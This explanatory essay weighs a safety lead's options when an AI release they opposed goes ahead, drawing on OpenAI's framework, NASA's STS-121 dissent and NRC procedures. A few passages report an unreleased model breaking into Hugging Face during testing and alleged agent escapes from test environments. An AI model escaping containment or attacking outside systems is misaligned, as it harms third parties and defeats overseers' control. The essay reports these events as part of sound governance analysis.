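# Whether AI safety staff should resign, keep objecting or implement when a release they opposed goes ahead

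## Who decides on a release, and what it means to be overruled

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The safety lead, whatever their job title, is the employee responsible for assessing those risks and advising on the release. Somebody else usually decides whether to release the model, which means making it available outside the company or more widely than before. If the safety lead gives reasons for refusing or delaying a release, and the decision-makers know those reasons but release the model anyway, the objection is overruled. The lead can then carry out the decision, keep objecting inside the company, take the objection outside it, or resign.

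Resigning, continuing to object and implementing the release all have defenders, who disagree about how much responsibility someone who argued against a release bears for it, and about what staying or leaving has changed in practice. The answer depends partly on who had the right to decide. A safety lead overruled by a chief executive who was entitled to make the decision is in a different position from one whose company broke its own rules.

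### Advice without a veto

Most of a safety lead's work before a release is measurement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. They separately test the safeguards, which are the refusals trained into the model, the monitoring of how people use it, and the limits on who gets access. The danger that remains with the safeguards running is called residual risk, and the lead's recommendation is mostly a judgement about whether it is small enough.

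Safety advisers usually have no power to block a release because the decision involves more than risk. The chief executive has to weigh the danger against the good the model would do and what would be lost by waiting, and answers to the board for the result. A veto would give the whole decision to someone whose job is to assess only the risk. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and launch dates, and often appoints the advisers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It argues that independent oversight in those industries helps to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and finds little such oversight in the AI companies' documents.

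### The procedure at OpenAI

OpenAI set out its decision rules in version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. The rules cover biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each area has a "High" threshold, at which a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it creates a new route. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

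The procedure starts with automated tests on every model the framework covers. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders from different departments. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or outside testing.

If a model needs new safeguards, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations in the information. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. Outright rejection is not one of these options, and OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted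 and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision, may accept residual risk, and may reject the SAG's recommendations. It may also decide without the SAG, so the group cannot hold up a decision. Leadership appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

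On paper, the board is the only body in the company that can overrule the chief executive, who makes the release decision. It can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can monitor the process, review decisions and demand reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left that committee in September 2024.

A safety lead's objection can fail at more than one of these points. The lead might not be a member of the SAG. If the group reads the lead's findings and recommends release, other people responsible for safety have overruled the lead, and the chief executive may never have had to reject anything. If the SAG agrees with the lead and the chief executive approves the release anyway, the disagreement is between the company's safety advisers as a group and its management.

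A release that safety staff opposed can still follow the company's rules. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but leadership makes the final judgement of what is sufficient. The company has also reserved the right to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. A safety lead could therefore be right that the safeguards fall short of last year's requirement, and the release could still comply.

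OpenAI undertakes to document the relevant reports to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise them. Developers usually publish such material in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The rules do not require the chief executive to answer the SAG's advice point by point, or the public account to mention that the decision went against that advice. They also make no provision for a dissent by one member of staff, so a safety lead who wants a disagreement on file has to put it there.

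### Changes during 2026

Parts of this procedure were changing by late 2026. In May, OpenAI announced a separate governance document to cover its duties under Californian and European law, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and during testing an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

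OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI had by then held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The post adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the board committee's oversight. Under the 2025 rules the SAG reviewed every covered deployment, so "may" could mean the group now has a looser role, but it could equally be imprecise wording in a blog post.

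The Financial Times and OpenAI also disagreed about who assesses the risks. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied on 18 August, and that both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

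The change's effect on objections matters more here than whether it counts as disbanding a team. Constantin concluded that no single team saw the whole picture anymore. OpenAI's answer about a common head of safety partly addresses this. With separate owners, the person who finds a problem may be a specialist in one field, while the head of safety takes it to the SAG. The specialist can then lose the argument before it reaches anyone with authority over the release.

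### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks of the same general kind. Outsiders often can't tell from such documents who may overrule whom. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied used phrases like "may consider" even for steps as large as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it scored highest on that criterion, at 75% against a median of zero. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning something close to it. Stelling and colleagues do not include Google DeepMind among the companies they credit with such a post. A safety lead can take an objection to a named officer, but the score does not establish that the officer can stop a release. The scores also rate documents as they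 stood in 2025, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and phrases like "as appropriate" do not clarify it.

### The parts of an objection

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model on a fixed date. Its safeguards are supposed to stop users from getting help with serious cyberattacks, but testers get past them in 8 of 100 attempts, above the company's own limit of 2. The safety lead objects and asks for a six-week delay. The chief executive, who has the authority to decide, releases the model on the planned date with added monitoring.

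The lead found 8 failures in 100 attempts, which exceeds the company's limit of 2. The lead fears that people who could not otherwise carry out a serious attack will get working help with one. The lead would be satisfied if the safeguards were repaired and a new test came in at or below the limit, and needs the six weeks to do this.

Other people can check and answer an objection that has all of these parts. If the standard is missing, the lead is reporting only a number and a feeling about it. If the requested change is missing, the chief executive cannot tell whether any version of the release would be acceptable, and may reasonably suspect that none would. The parts also make it clear that the chief executive's reply, added monitoring, leaves the failure rate unchanged and is a different remedy from the one the lead asked for. How well that remedy works depends on its speed. Constantin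 reports that the monitoring OpenAI made compulsory for its most capable training runs in 2026 aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That might be fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion into a network, but it would not help if a user had already copied down the answer.

### Four ways to lose the argument

The chief executive might overrule the lead on the facts, by denying that the safeguards are as weak as the test suggests. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. If the true failure rate were 2 in 100 and the attempts were independent, testers would see 8 or more failures only about once in a thousand such tests. A better argument is that ordinary users would get past the safeguards far less often than expert testers do. This claim can be investigated, and a mistake about it could do serious harm. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that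 broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Or the chief executive might accept the figure of 8 and still think the release worthwhile, because the model will do a lot of good, delay is expensive, or a competitor's model already offers attackers the same help. They then disagree about how to weigh risk against benefit. The lead's expertise counts for less here, because someone can know how often a safeguard fails without knowing how many failures a useful product justifies. But the limit of 2 presumably came from an earlier weighing, before a launch date was at stake, and the lead can fairly ask what has changed since.

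Sometimes a release goes ahead because there is no time to repair and retest before the deadline, as when results arrive on Friday for a Tuesday launch. Nobody has rejected the safety lead's finding or reasoning, so the question stays open after the release and the lead can still press for the repair. If a company's results regularly arrive too late to act on, it has in effect decided in advance to put the launch date ahead of the findings.

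The hardest case to interpret is when the lead sends a recommendation, no one replies, and the model ships. The lead has been overruled if the recommendation reached someone with authority over the release, even though nobody gave a reason. If it went only to a middle manager who never opened it, the people who decided have not overruled the lead, whose first job is to make sure they hear the objection.

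In the invented case, the chief executive kept the release date and added a safeguard. That looks like a judgment about acceptable risk, made under deadline pressure, but the lead would have to ask to be sure. The answer affects what to do next, because new evidence might reverse a decision based on the facts but probably wouldn't change one about how much risk is acceptable.

### The options, and what exit and voice leave out

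Implementing means doing one's part in the release, including running its safeguards. Continued objection means staying in the job and openly arguing against the decision after it is made. It can take several forms. A recorded dissent is a written statement of disagreement kept with the decision. Escalation means taking the objection to a higher authority in the company, up to the board. A lead who refuses to sign declines to certify the release or its safety report but keeps the job. External disclosure means giving information about the risk to a regulator, an outside evaluator, the press or the public, and whistleblower law protects some of these disclosures. A resignation is public if the lead gives the disagreement as the reason, and quiet otherwise.

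| Option | Still in post? | Takes part in the release? | Who newly hears the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Recorded dissent | Yes | Usually | Whoever later reads the file |
| Escalation | Yes | Possibly, while waiting for an answer | Senior managers or the board |
| Refusal to sign | Yes | Withholds the signature, may do other work | Whoever needed the signature |
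| External disclosure | Either | Either | Regulator, evaluator, press or public |
| Public resignation | No | Stops | Anyone who follows the news |
| Quiet resignation | No | Stops | Nobody |

A lead can combine several of these steps. In the invented case, the lead could file a dissent in the morning, set up the extra monitoring in the afternoon, and write to the board that evening. Other steps come in sequence. A lead might escalate without success, refuse to sign the system card, and only then resign. The order matters because some steps rule out others. After resigning, the lead can no longer run the safeguards, withhold a signature, or see new test results. External disclosure can come before or after a departure.

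Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* offers the best-known way of sorting such choices. Hirschman, an economist, argued that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). The organisation can learn from complaints what is wrong, whereas departures show only that something is. Loyal members tend to put off leaving and to speak up, particularly if they think someone will listen.

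Hirschman also thought that easy exit could weaken voice. In his example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have explained what had gone wrong. The same worry applies to safety staff, since those most troubled by a release are likely to be the ones who leave over it. But exit and voice do not always compete. Hirschman observed in 1993 that the wave of people leaving East Germany in 1989 had helped prompt street protests by those who wanted to stay.

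The scheme needs some adjustment for employees. A customer risks little by complaining, but a manager may see an employee's complaint as disloyalty. A loyal employee may therefore keep quiet. Later writers added "neglect" or "toleration" for people who see the problem but stay and say nothing.

Even with that addition, the scheme has no category for taking part in the act one opposed. A parent who keeps a child at a failing school and complains to the head does not make the school worse by doing so. A safety lead who stays, however, may configure the monitoring, draft the system card and tell the launch team that the safeguards are live. If two leads both stay and object in the same words, but only one helps release the model, Hirschman's terms still put them in the same category. Anyone who thinks people are responsible for what they do, as well as for what they say and whether they leave,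 will want to separate the two, so the table has its own column for participation.

### Where the evidence comes from

Public records seldom show a named safety lead objecting to a particular release and being overruled. This is unsurprising given the procedures described above, since the advice stays in internal files and the company writes the public account. Lawsuits may reveal more, because they can put internal memos into evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. Those allegations are about testing, and a court has yet to try them.

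For now, much of the evidence about overruled objections comes from other professions and from AI staff who fell out with their company over its general direction or its treatment of safety work. Neither is a perfect match for a dispute over one release. Someone who resigns over a company's direction has usually lost many arguments, and it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed to the decision. An engineer who refuses to certify a structure may be able to cite a professional licence and a legal duty, but a safety lead at an AI company has no equivalent licence.

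## The case for implementing the decision

People who defend implementing think that once someone with the authority to decide has heard a safety lead's objection and rejected it, the lead should usually help the release go as well as it can. The lead doesn't have to pretend to agree. Their reasons concern both how organisations work and who has the right to decide.

### Disagree and commit

An organisation has to be able to act while its members still disagree, because they may never agree on hard questions. Managers call one way of doing this "disagree and commit", in which people argue openly before a decision and then all work to make it succeed. Business Insider traces the approach to Andy Grove, a former chief executive of Intel. Its best-known statement is *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, the 2016 letter to Amazon shareholders by Jeff Bezos, who founded the company and was its chief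 executive at the time.

Bezos's example was a decision he had opposed himself. His team wanted to make a new Amazon Studios production, and he told them it might not be interesting enough, would be complicated to produce, and didn't have very good business terms. They still wanted to go ahead, so he replied at once that he disagreed but would commit, and hoped it would become the most watched thing Amazon had ever made. Waiting for the team to convince him would have taken much longer.

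If the company is going to release the model anyway and the safety lead sets up the monitoring slowly or carelessly, the public will have less protection against the risk the lead warned about.

Bezos wanted a light process for reversible decisions, but Pollock, in *Jeff Bezos on Fast, High Quality Decision-Making*, quotes him as saying that irreversible ones need slow and careful deliberation. Gupta (2017), in *3 Ways Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Makes Tough Decisions*, summarized the advice as "Any decision can be undone", which is more than Bezos claimed. A model release is only partly reversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, or undo an attack carried out with either.

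Bezos also told teams with fundamentally different aims to escalate quickly, because otherwise whoever has more stamina wins. A safety lead and a head of product may well have such different aims. Bezos had the power to refuse, so his example is weak evidence that a subordinate can disagree as freely as he did.

### The ethic of neutrality

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a defence based on authority in *The Possibility of Administrative Ethics* (1985), an article about public officials. Under what he calls the ethic of neutrality, officials should follow the principles behind the policies they carry out rather than their own. They can argue with their superiors while a policy is being made, but once the decision is final they should carry it out faithfully or resign.

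Thompson set out this view to criticise it, but there is a serious case for it. Voters choose a government and can remove it, but they don't elect the officials who carry out its policies. If officials carried out only the policies they agreed with, the result would depend on which official handled each one. When the argument is applied to an AI company, the chief executive takes the place of the minister.

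### Keeping influence and running the safeguards

A chief executive who expects the safety lead to keep fighting long after every lost argument has a reason to stop asking for their view, or to ask too late for it to matter. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, wanted his staff to say "yes if" rather than "no because". O'Connor (2007) explained in the *NASA at 50 Oral History Project* that it is easy to tell designers they can't do something because it violates a standard, but harder and more helpful to work out what would make the design equally safe.

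O'Connor was describing a good attitude and offered no evidence that obstructive advisers lose their influence. Always going along can also weaken a lead's influence, because a chief executive who expects it can ignore the lead's advice without consequence. The argument therefore works best for a lead who chooses which decisions to fight.

The lead's knowledge is another reason to stay involved. Someone who has watched testers defeat the safeguards knows which methods worked and what the monitors should look for. If that person steps aside, the job may go to someone who knows less, or who never thought the risk was serious.

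*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a broader version of this point. It says that some roles at leading AI companies might be among the best for reducing risk, because much of the important safety and security work happens there. But its overall view is that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role and the company.

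Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thought this might be where he could do the most for safety, though he was unsure. Yet in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives at least a one-in-ten chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. His reasoning supports working at a company whose direction worries you, but it doesn't follow that he would help with a release he had opposed.

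*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees, arguing that one more researcher will not improve the odds much, even one who resists the company's incentives. Some of those incentives are financial. Carlsmith accepts that safety staff who own shares in their company can lose a lot of money by deciding in favour of safety, and he decided to take the shares for now and keep the question open. A lead who concludes that it is best to stay and run the safeguards should remember that they also benefit financially from staying.

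### NASA's three choices

Under NASA's rules for space flight programmes, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either be "willing to fully support the decision" or raise a Formal Dissent. If there is time, the two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dissent goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision. Management records its answer and gives it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the Administrator, the head of the agency.

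NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a staff presentation archived in 2008, lists the same three choices under an older name. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* reserves the third choice for disagreements important enough to safety, the mission or the agency to need review at a higher level. Staff have also used the procedure for objections outside engineering. *Flying* reported in 2025 that more than 280 current and former employees had signed a formal dissent against changes dictated by the White House.

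The middle choice, supporting a decision despite disagreeing with it, makes implementing respectable for someone who disagrees. Managers can reasonably infer that an engineer who makes this choice finds the decision tolerable, partly because the engineer could have taken the third choice and raised a dissent. OpenAI's 2025 rules have no such third choice, so a safety lead there who goes along with a release may be doing so only because there was nowhere to take the disagreement.

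### The launch of STS-121

In 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot air entered through the hole on the way back to Earth and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. On the next shuttle flight, in July 2005, Discovery's tank shed another piece of foam weighing about a pound.

NASA removed the part of the tank that this second piece came from. That left the ice-frost ramps, foam coverings on 37 metal brackets. Engineers tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one. The largest piece anyone had seen come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one of these could destroy a shuttle if it came off at the worst moment and place.

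NASA rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning that a catastrophic strike was likely within about 100 flights. It planned only about 17 more flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Discovery's next mission, STS-121, would be the first shuttle flight with a system officially in the "unacceptable risk" category.

At a two-day review in June 2006, O'Connor and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against launching. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes propulsion engineers from three NASA centres who also called the risk unacceptable. But most of the review board voted to fly, and O'Connor's own office was split, so the disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers.

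Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records his reasons:

- In 114 shuttle flights, the ramps had never caused the loss of a shuttle. The models predicted a worse problem than NASA had seen, so he didn't fully trust them.
- NASA had no better design ready, and a hurried change could make things worse.
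- The shuttle would retire in 2010. Waiting now could force NASA to fly six missions in the last year to finish the space station.
- If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter on the station until a rescue.

Griffin accepted that losing another shuttle would end the programme, but he didn't believe he was risking the crew. He also put the argument from authority bluntly, saying that "Advisors advise" and the Administrator decides. He said the safety chief and chief engineer had to worry about this one flight, while his job was to consider the whole programme.

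The crew could take refuge on the space station, so both advisers feared losing the shuttle rather than the people in it, and neither appealed. The station could support the crew for about 82 days, and NASA expected to launch a second shuttle, Atlantis, 41 to 47 days after calling for it. Scolese called a stay on the station "an undesirable situation" but a workable one, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*.

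A weakness in the plan was that Atlantis would fly with the same ramps, which O'Connor admitted there would be no time to change. He thought a foam strike on the first flight would probably fall within the risks engineers already understood, making a second launch easier to justify, but he expected "a big discussion" first.

O'Connor also had little to gain from an appeal, because Griffin would have heard it, and he had already sat through the review and formally accepted the risk. In Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch*, O'Connor said he had told Griffin that he would have appealed if he had thought the astronauts' lives were in danger. He had acted on such a concern before, quitting as head of the shuttle programme ten years earlier over a reorganisation that he believed threatened crew safety. This time, he said, he "wasn't anywhere close to that".

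Both men still had to sign the certificate of flight readiness, and they crossed out the printed statement that they concurred with proceeding. Harwood (2006) reports in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle, but would not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the station. O'Connor also wrote "no go", but added that he concurred with proceeding because Griffin had accepted the risk.

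### What the safe landing proves

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing is very weak evidence that Griffin was right, because it was by far the most likely result even if O'Connor and Scolese were right.

If "probable" meant an even chance of at least one catastrophic strike in 100 flights, with the same risk each time, the risk on any one flight would be about 0.7%. More than 99 flights in 100 would then escape such a strike. Griffin's own evidence has the same problem, because at that risk there would still be about a 45% chance of 114 flights in a row without a loss from the ramps.

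The same calculation also supports Griffin's position. Over the 17 flights NASA had left, the chance of a catastrophic strike was about 11%, so he could fairly deny that one was "probable" even if the engineers were right about 100 flights. Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) reports that Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, agreed with the rating but thought the ramps were an acceptable risk for a few flights while engineers worked on a new design.

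It is fairer to judge the decision by what Griffin knew and how he used it. He listened to his critics for two days, explained himself in public and had a rescue plan. But he relied heavily on flight history, and seven members of a panel that had reviewed NASA's safety work had warned the agency that past flights could not replace objective evidence, as quoted by NASA Watch. Griffin had also given the 2010 deadline as one of his reasons. Hale denied that schedule pressure had any place in safety decisions, but O'Connor said there was "definitely schedule pressure".

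STS-121 is a good precedent for a safety lead to implement a decision on conditions. O'Connor and Scolese went along with the launch because they believed the crew could take refuge in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. But the people an AI-assisted cyberattack would hurt are mostly outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and they have no similar refuge.

### Thompson's objection to "obey or resign"

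Thompson thought the ethic of neutrality lets officials avoid examining their own part in a policy. If the only choices are to obey or resign, an official who stays can treat the moral question as settled by someone else, even though staying and doing the work is also a choice, made again with each new task. He also feared that people with strong convictions would leave government, and only those who never objected to anything would remain.

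He pointed out that officials use their own judgement all the time, and this applies strongly to safety work. A chief executive can order "added monitoring", but someone else then has to decide what the monitors look for, how many false alarms are tolerable, and how quickly a person must check each alert. Whoever makes those choices partly determines how dangerous the release is, so they can't truthfully claim to be just carrying out a decision.

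Defenders of implementing can accept all of this. If the work requires judgement, that is a good reason to have it done by the person who worries most about the risk. A lead can also commit to a decision without handing over responsibility for it. Thompson's objection defeats a lead whose only defence is that the chief executive decided, but a lead who says "I thought this was wrong, and I helped because the safeguards would have been worse without me" is making a moral claim that other people can examine and reject.

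### Elected governments and private companies

The argument from authority is stronger in government than in an AI company, because people who dislike a government's policy can vote against it. Most of the people a cyberattack would hurt have no vote in the company that released the model, and may never have used it. Carlsmith writes that no private company should be in a position to impose a risk of human extinction on everyone. A single release with weak safeguards is a much smaller matter, but it raises the same question of who gave the chief executive the right to decide for the public.

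Defenders of implementing the decision can reply that if a safety lead could stop a release by withholding work nobody else could do, the decision would only move from the chief executive to another unelected person. The law leaves most release decisions to companies, and the lead took the job knowing who would make them.

These are good reasons not to sabotage a release or secretly delay it, but they don't show that the lead has to help. A lead who openly declines to take part leaves the chief executive free to go ahead with other staff. In a private company, the case for taking part therefore depends mostly on whether the lead's work would make the release safer.

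### Implementing in the invented case

In the invented case, testers beat the safeguards in 8 of 100 attempts, when the limit was 2. A lead who implements the decision can start by making sure the added monitoring catches the methods that worked in those 8 attempts.

The monitors also need a rule for when to restrict or withdraw the model, which the lead can ask the chief executive to agree to before the launch. For example, the company might limit the model's cyber features to vetted customers after one confirmed case of a user getting working help with a serious attack, and take the model offline after a second. The rule should name the person who acts on it, so that the company can respond quickly without reopening the whole argument.

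NASA's managers made plans of this kind for STS-121. According to SpaceRef, they would call for the rescue shuttle no later than about ten days into the flight. They also had a team working on new ramps, with three designs being tested, and hoped to start fitting the new ones in the autumn.

The lead can also ask for a review date, ideally six weeks after the release, when the repair the lead wanted would have been ready. Testers could repeat the original 100 attempts. If the safeguards were no better, testers would see 2 or fewer failures only about once in 90 such tests. But a half-finished repair that still failed 4 times in 100 would produce 2 or fewer failures nearly a quarter of the time, so a larger test would be worth the expense. The lead and the chief executive should also agree in advance what happens if the model fails again or the repair isn't finished.

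Implementing the decision cannot include making a false statement. If a colleague drafts a system card saying that the safeguards met the company's limit, the lead has to correct it. An honest card could report 8 failures in 100, the limit of 2, and the decision to release with extra monitoring. It could leave out the methods that got past the safeguards, which would help attackers, and it wouldn't have to name the people who objected. A card that called the safeguards "robust" and left out the test result would be harder to judge, because each sentence might be defensible but readers would think the model had passed.

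STS-121 is a small warning about letting other people write a dissenter's statement. O'Connor and Scolese (2006) say in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying, so the statement did not hide their disagreement. A NASA spokesman said that the two men had "composed it together", but O'Connor told a reporter that the public affairs office had written it and that they had approved it.

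The two men crossed out the sentence on the certificate that they didn't believe and wrote in what they believed. A safety lead can do the same with a draft system card. If the company insists on the false version, the lead can refuse to sign it and still run the monitoring.

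## The case for objecting further inside the company

After a company decides to release a model, it still chooses who gets access first, sets the rules for monitoring, and later decides whether to add features, widen access or withdraw the model. Defenders of continued objection think that a safety lead who stops arguing after the release decision gives up the chance to influence the later ones.

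The evidence also changes after release. In the invented case, the lead starts with a single test in which 8 of 100 attempts got past the safeguards. A month after release, the company will have real users, some of them trying to misuse the model, and a log of what the added monitoring caught or missed. Someone who is still objecting is more likely to search that material for signs of trouble than someone who has moved on to the next model.

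Writing the objection down helps because people forget and change jobs. A board member or new head of safety who reads a clear dissent a year later knows what the risk was, who accepted it and what to check.

### From a note on file to a refusal

The mildest step is a recorded dissent, which should state the full objection and what evidence would change the lead's mind. The company loses nothing by keeping it. But perhaps nobody will read it, and filing it can make the lead feel the matter is finished even though the risk hasn't changed.

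Asking for written reasons shifts some of the work to the decision-maker. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of dissent procedures at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) practice under which a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. If the chief executive in the invented case writes that the monitoring will stop attackers before they get useful help, the lead can check that claim after the launch. If the chief executive says only "we considered everything", the lead has nothing to check but can put that on file too.

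Staff can next escalate to the board, which at OpenAI is the only body that can reverse the chief executive. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports, from five people familiar with the matter, that employees took security concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. NDTV, which carried the same story, quotes OpenAI's reply that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. Two people also said the company had begun to change its approach, and one said an executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Complaints that seem to have no effect for years may still be useful when managers decide to fix the problem, although the attack on Hugging Face in July probably did more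 to change their minds.

Going to the board can also be risky. After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager there, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments stealing its secrets. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had fired him in 2024 for leaking other information and that the real motive was political, while OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering a similar memo can tell who is right.

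A joint objection makes it harder for managers to blame one person's temperament or to punish one person. The value of extra signatures depends on what the signatories know. If five people sign but all rely on the same test, the chief executive learns little more about how often the safeguards fail than if one had signed. The chief executive does learn that five people who understand the result think the risk is too high, which matters more when the argument is about how much risk to accept.

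Refusing to sign goes further because it withholds something the company wants. The refusal can stop the release until somebody gives way, unless another manager can sign in the lead's place. In that case, it is only a very noticeable dissent.

The strongest step short of leaving is to refuse one task. A safety lead might decline to tell customers that the safeguards are ready but keep running the monitoring. Refusing a task has a partial legal precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a set of proposals for a possible US government AI project, cites a 1980 Supreme Court case which established that workers can refuse a task they reasonably fear will seriously injure them. A safety lead usually fears harm to other people, so the precedent doesn't apply directly.

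Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any technical employee immediately halt the training of a model if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. A company could adopt the same rule for releases, so that the lead could delay one by a day or two but not veto it.

### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

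The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has written down what should happen to an objection in more detail than most organisations. Its Differing Professional Opinion programme lets staff challenge a technical, legal or policy position after the agency has adopted it. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents still in draft.

Nearly all employees and contractors can file, alone or as a group. The current management directive (NRC, 2023) requires the form to describe the agency's position, the differing view, its importance for safety, the likely consequences of not adopting it, and some alternatives. The person filing also rates how urgent the issue is and can suggest experts to review it. Someone who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to file for them, though a public records request might still reveal who they are.

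| Step | Who acts | Time goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the form | Programme manager | 10 |
| Trying to settle the matter informally | Programme manager, with both sides | 10 |
| Appointing a panel | Programme manager, with both sides and the head of enforcement | 10 |
| Reviewing the issue and writing a report | Panel, normally three people | 75 |
| Deciding | Head of the office or region that took the position | 30 |
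| Filing an appeal | The employee (contractors cannot appeal) | 15 |
| Deciding the appeal | The NRC's top manager, or its commissioners | 77 |

The panel normally includes someone the employee proposed. Its members should have no authority over the employee and, as far as possible, should have had no part in forming the disputed position. The panel and the employee first agree on a short summary of the issues, so that the review addresses the right question. The employee's qualifications and possible motives shouldn't affect the review.

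The panel's conclusions don't bind the decision-maker, who must still give the employee a written explanation. The appeal decision is final. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years and may publish it if the employee asks. Throughout the process, the employee must still do any work that follows from the decision.

The head of the office whose position is in dispute usually makes the first decision. In a case about how the NRC was closing a long-running reactor safety issue, the director of the office that regulates reactors appointed the three reviewers (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). Eight months later, Leeds wrote to the agency's top manager with his views on the employee's appeal, according to the list of documents that NRC (2010) released. The appeal matters because it takes the question to someone who didn't make the first decision.

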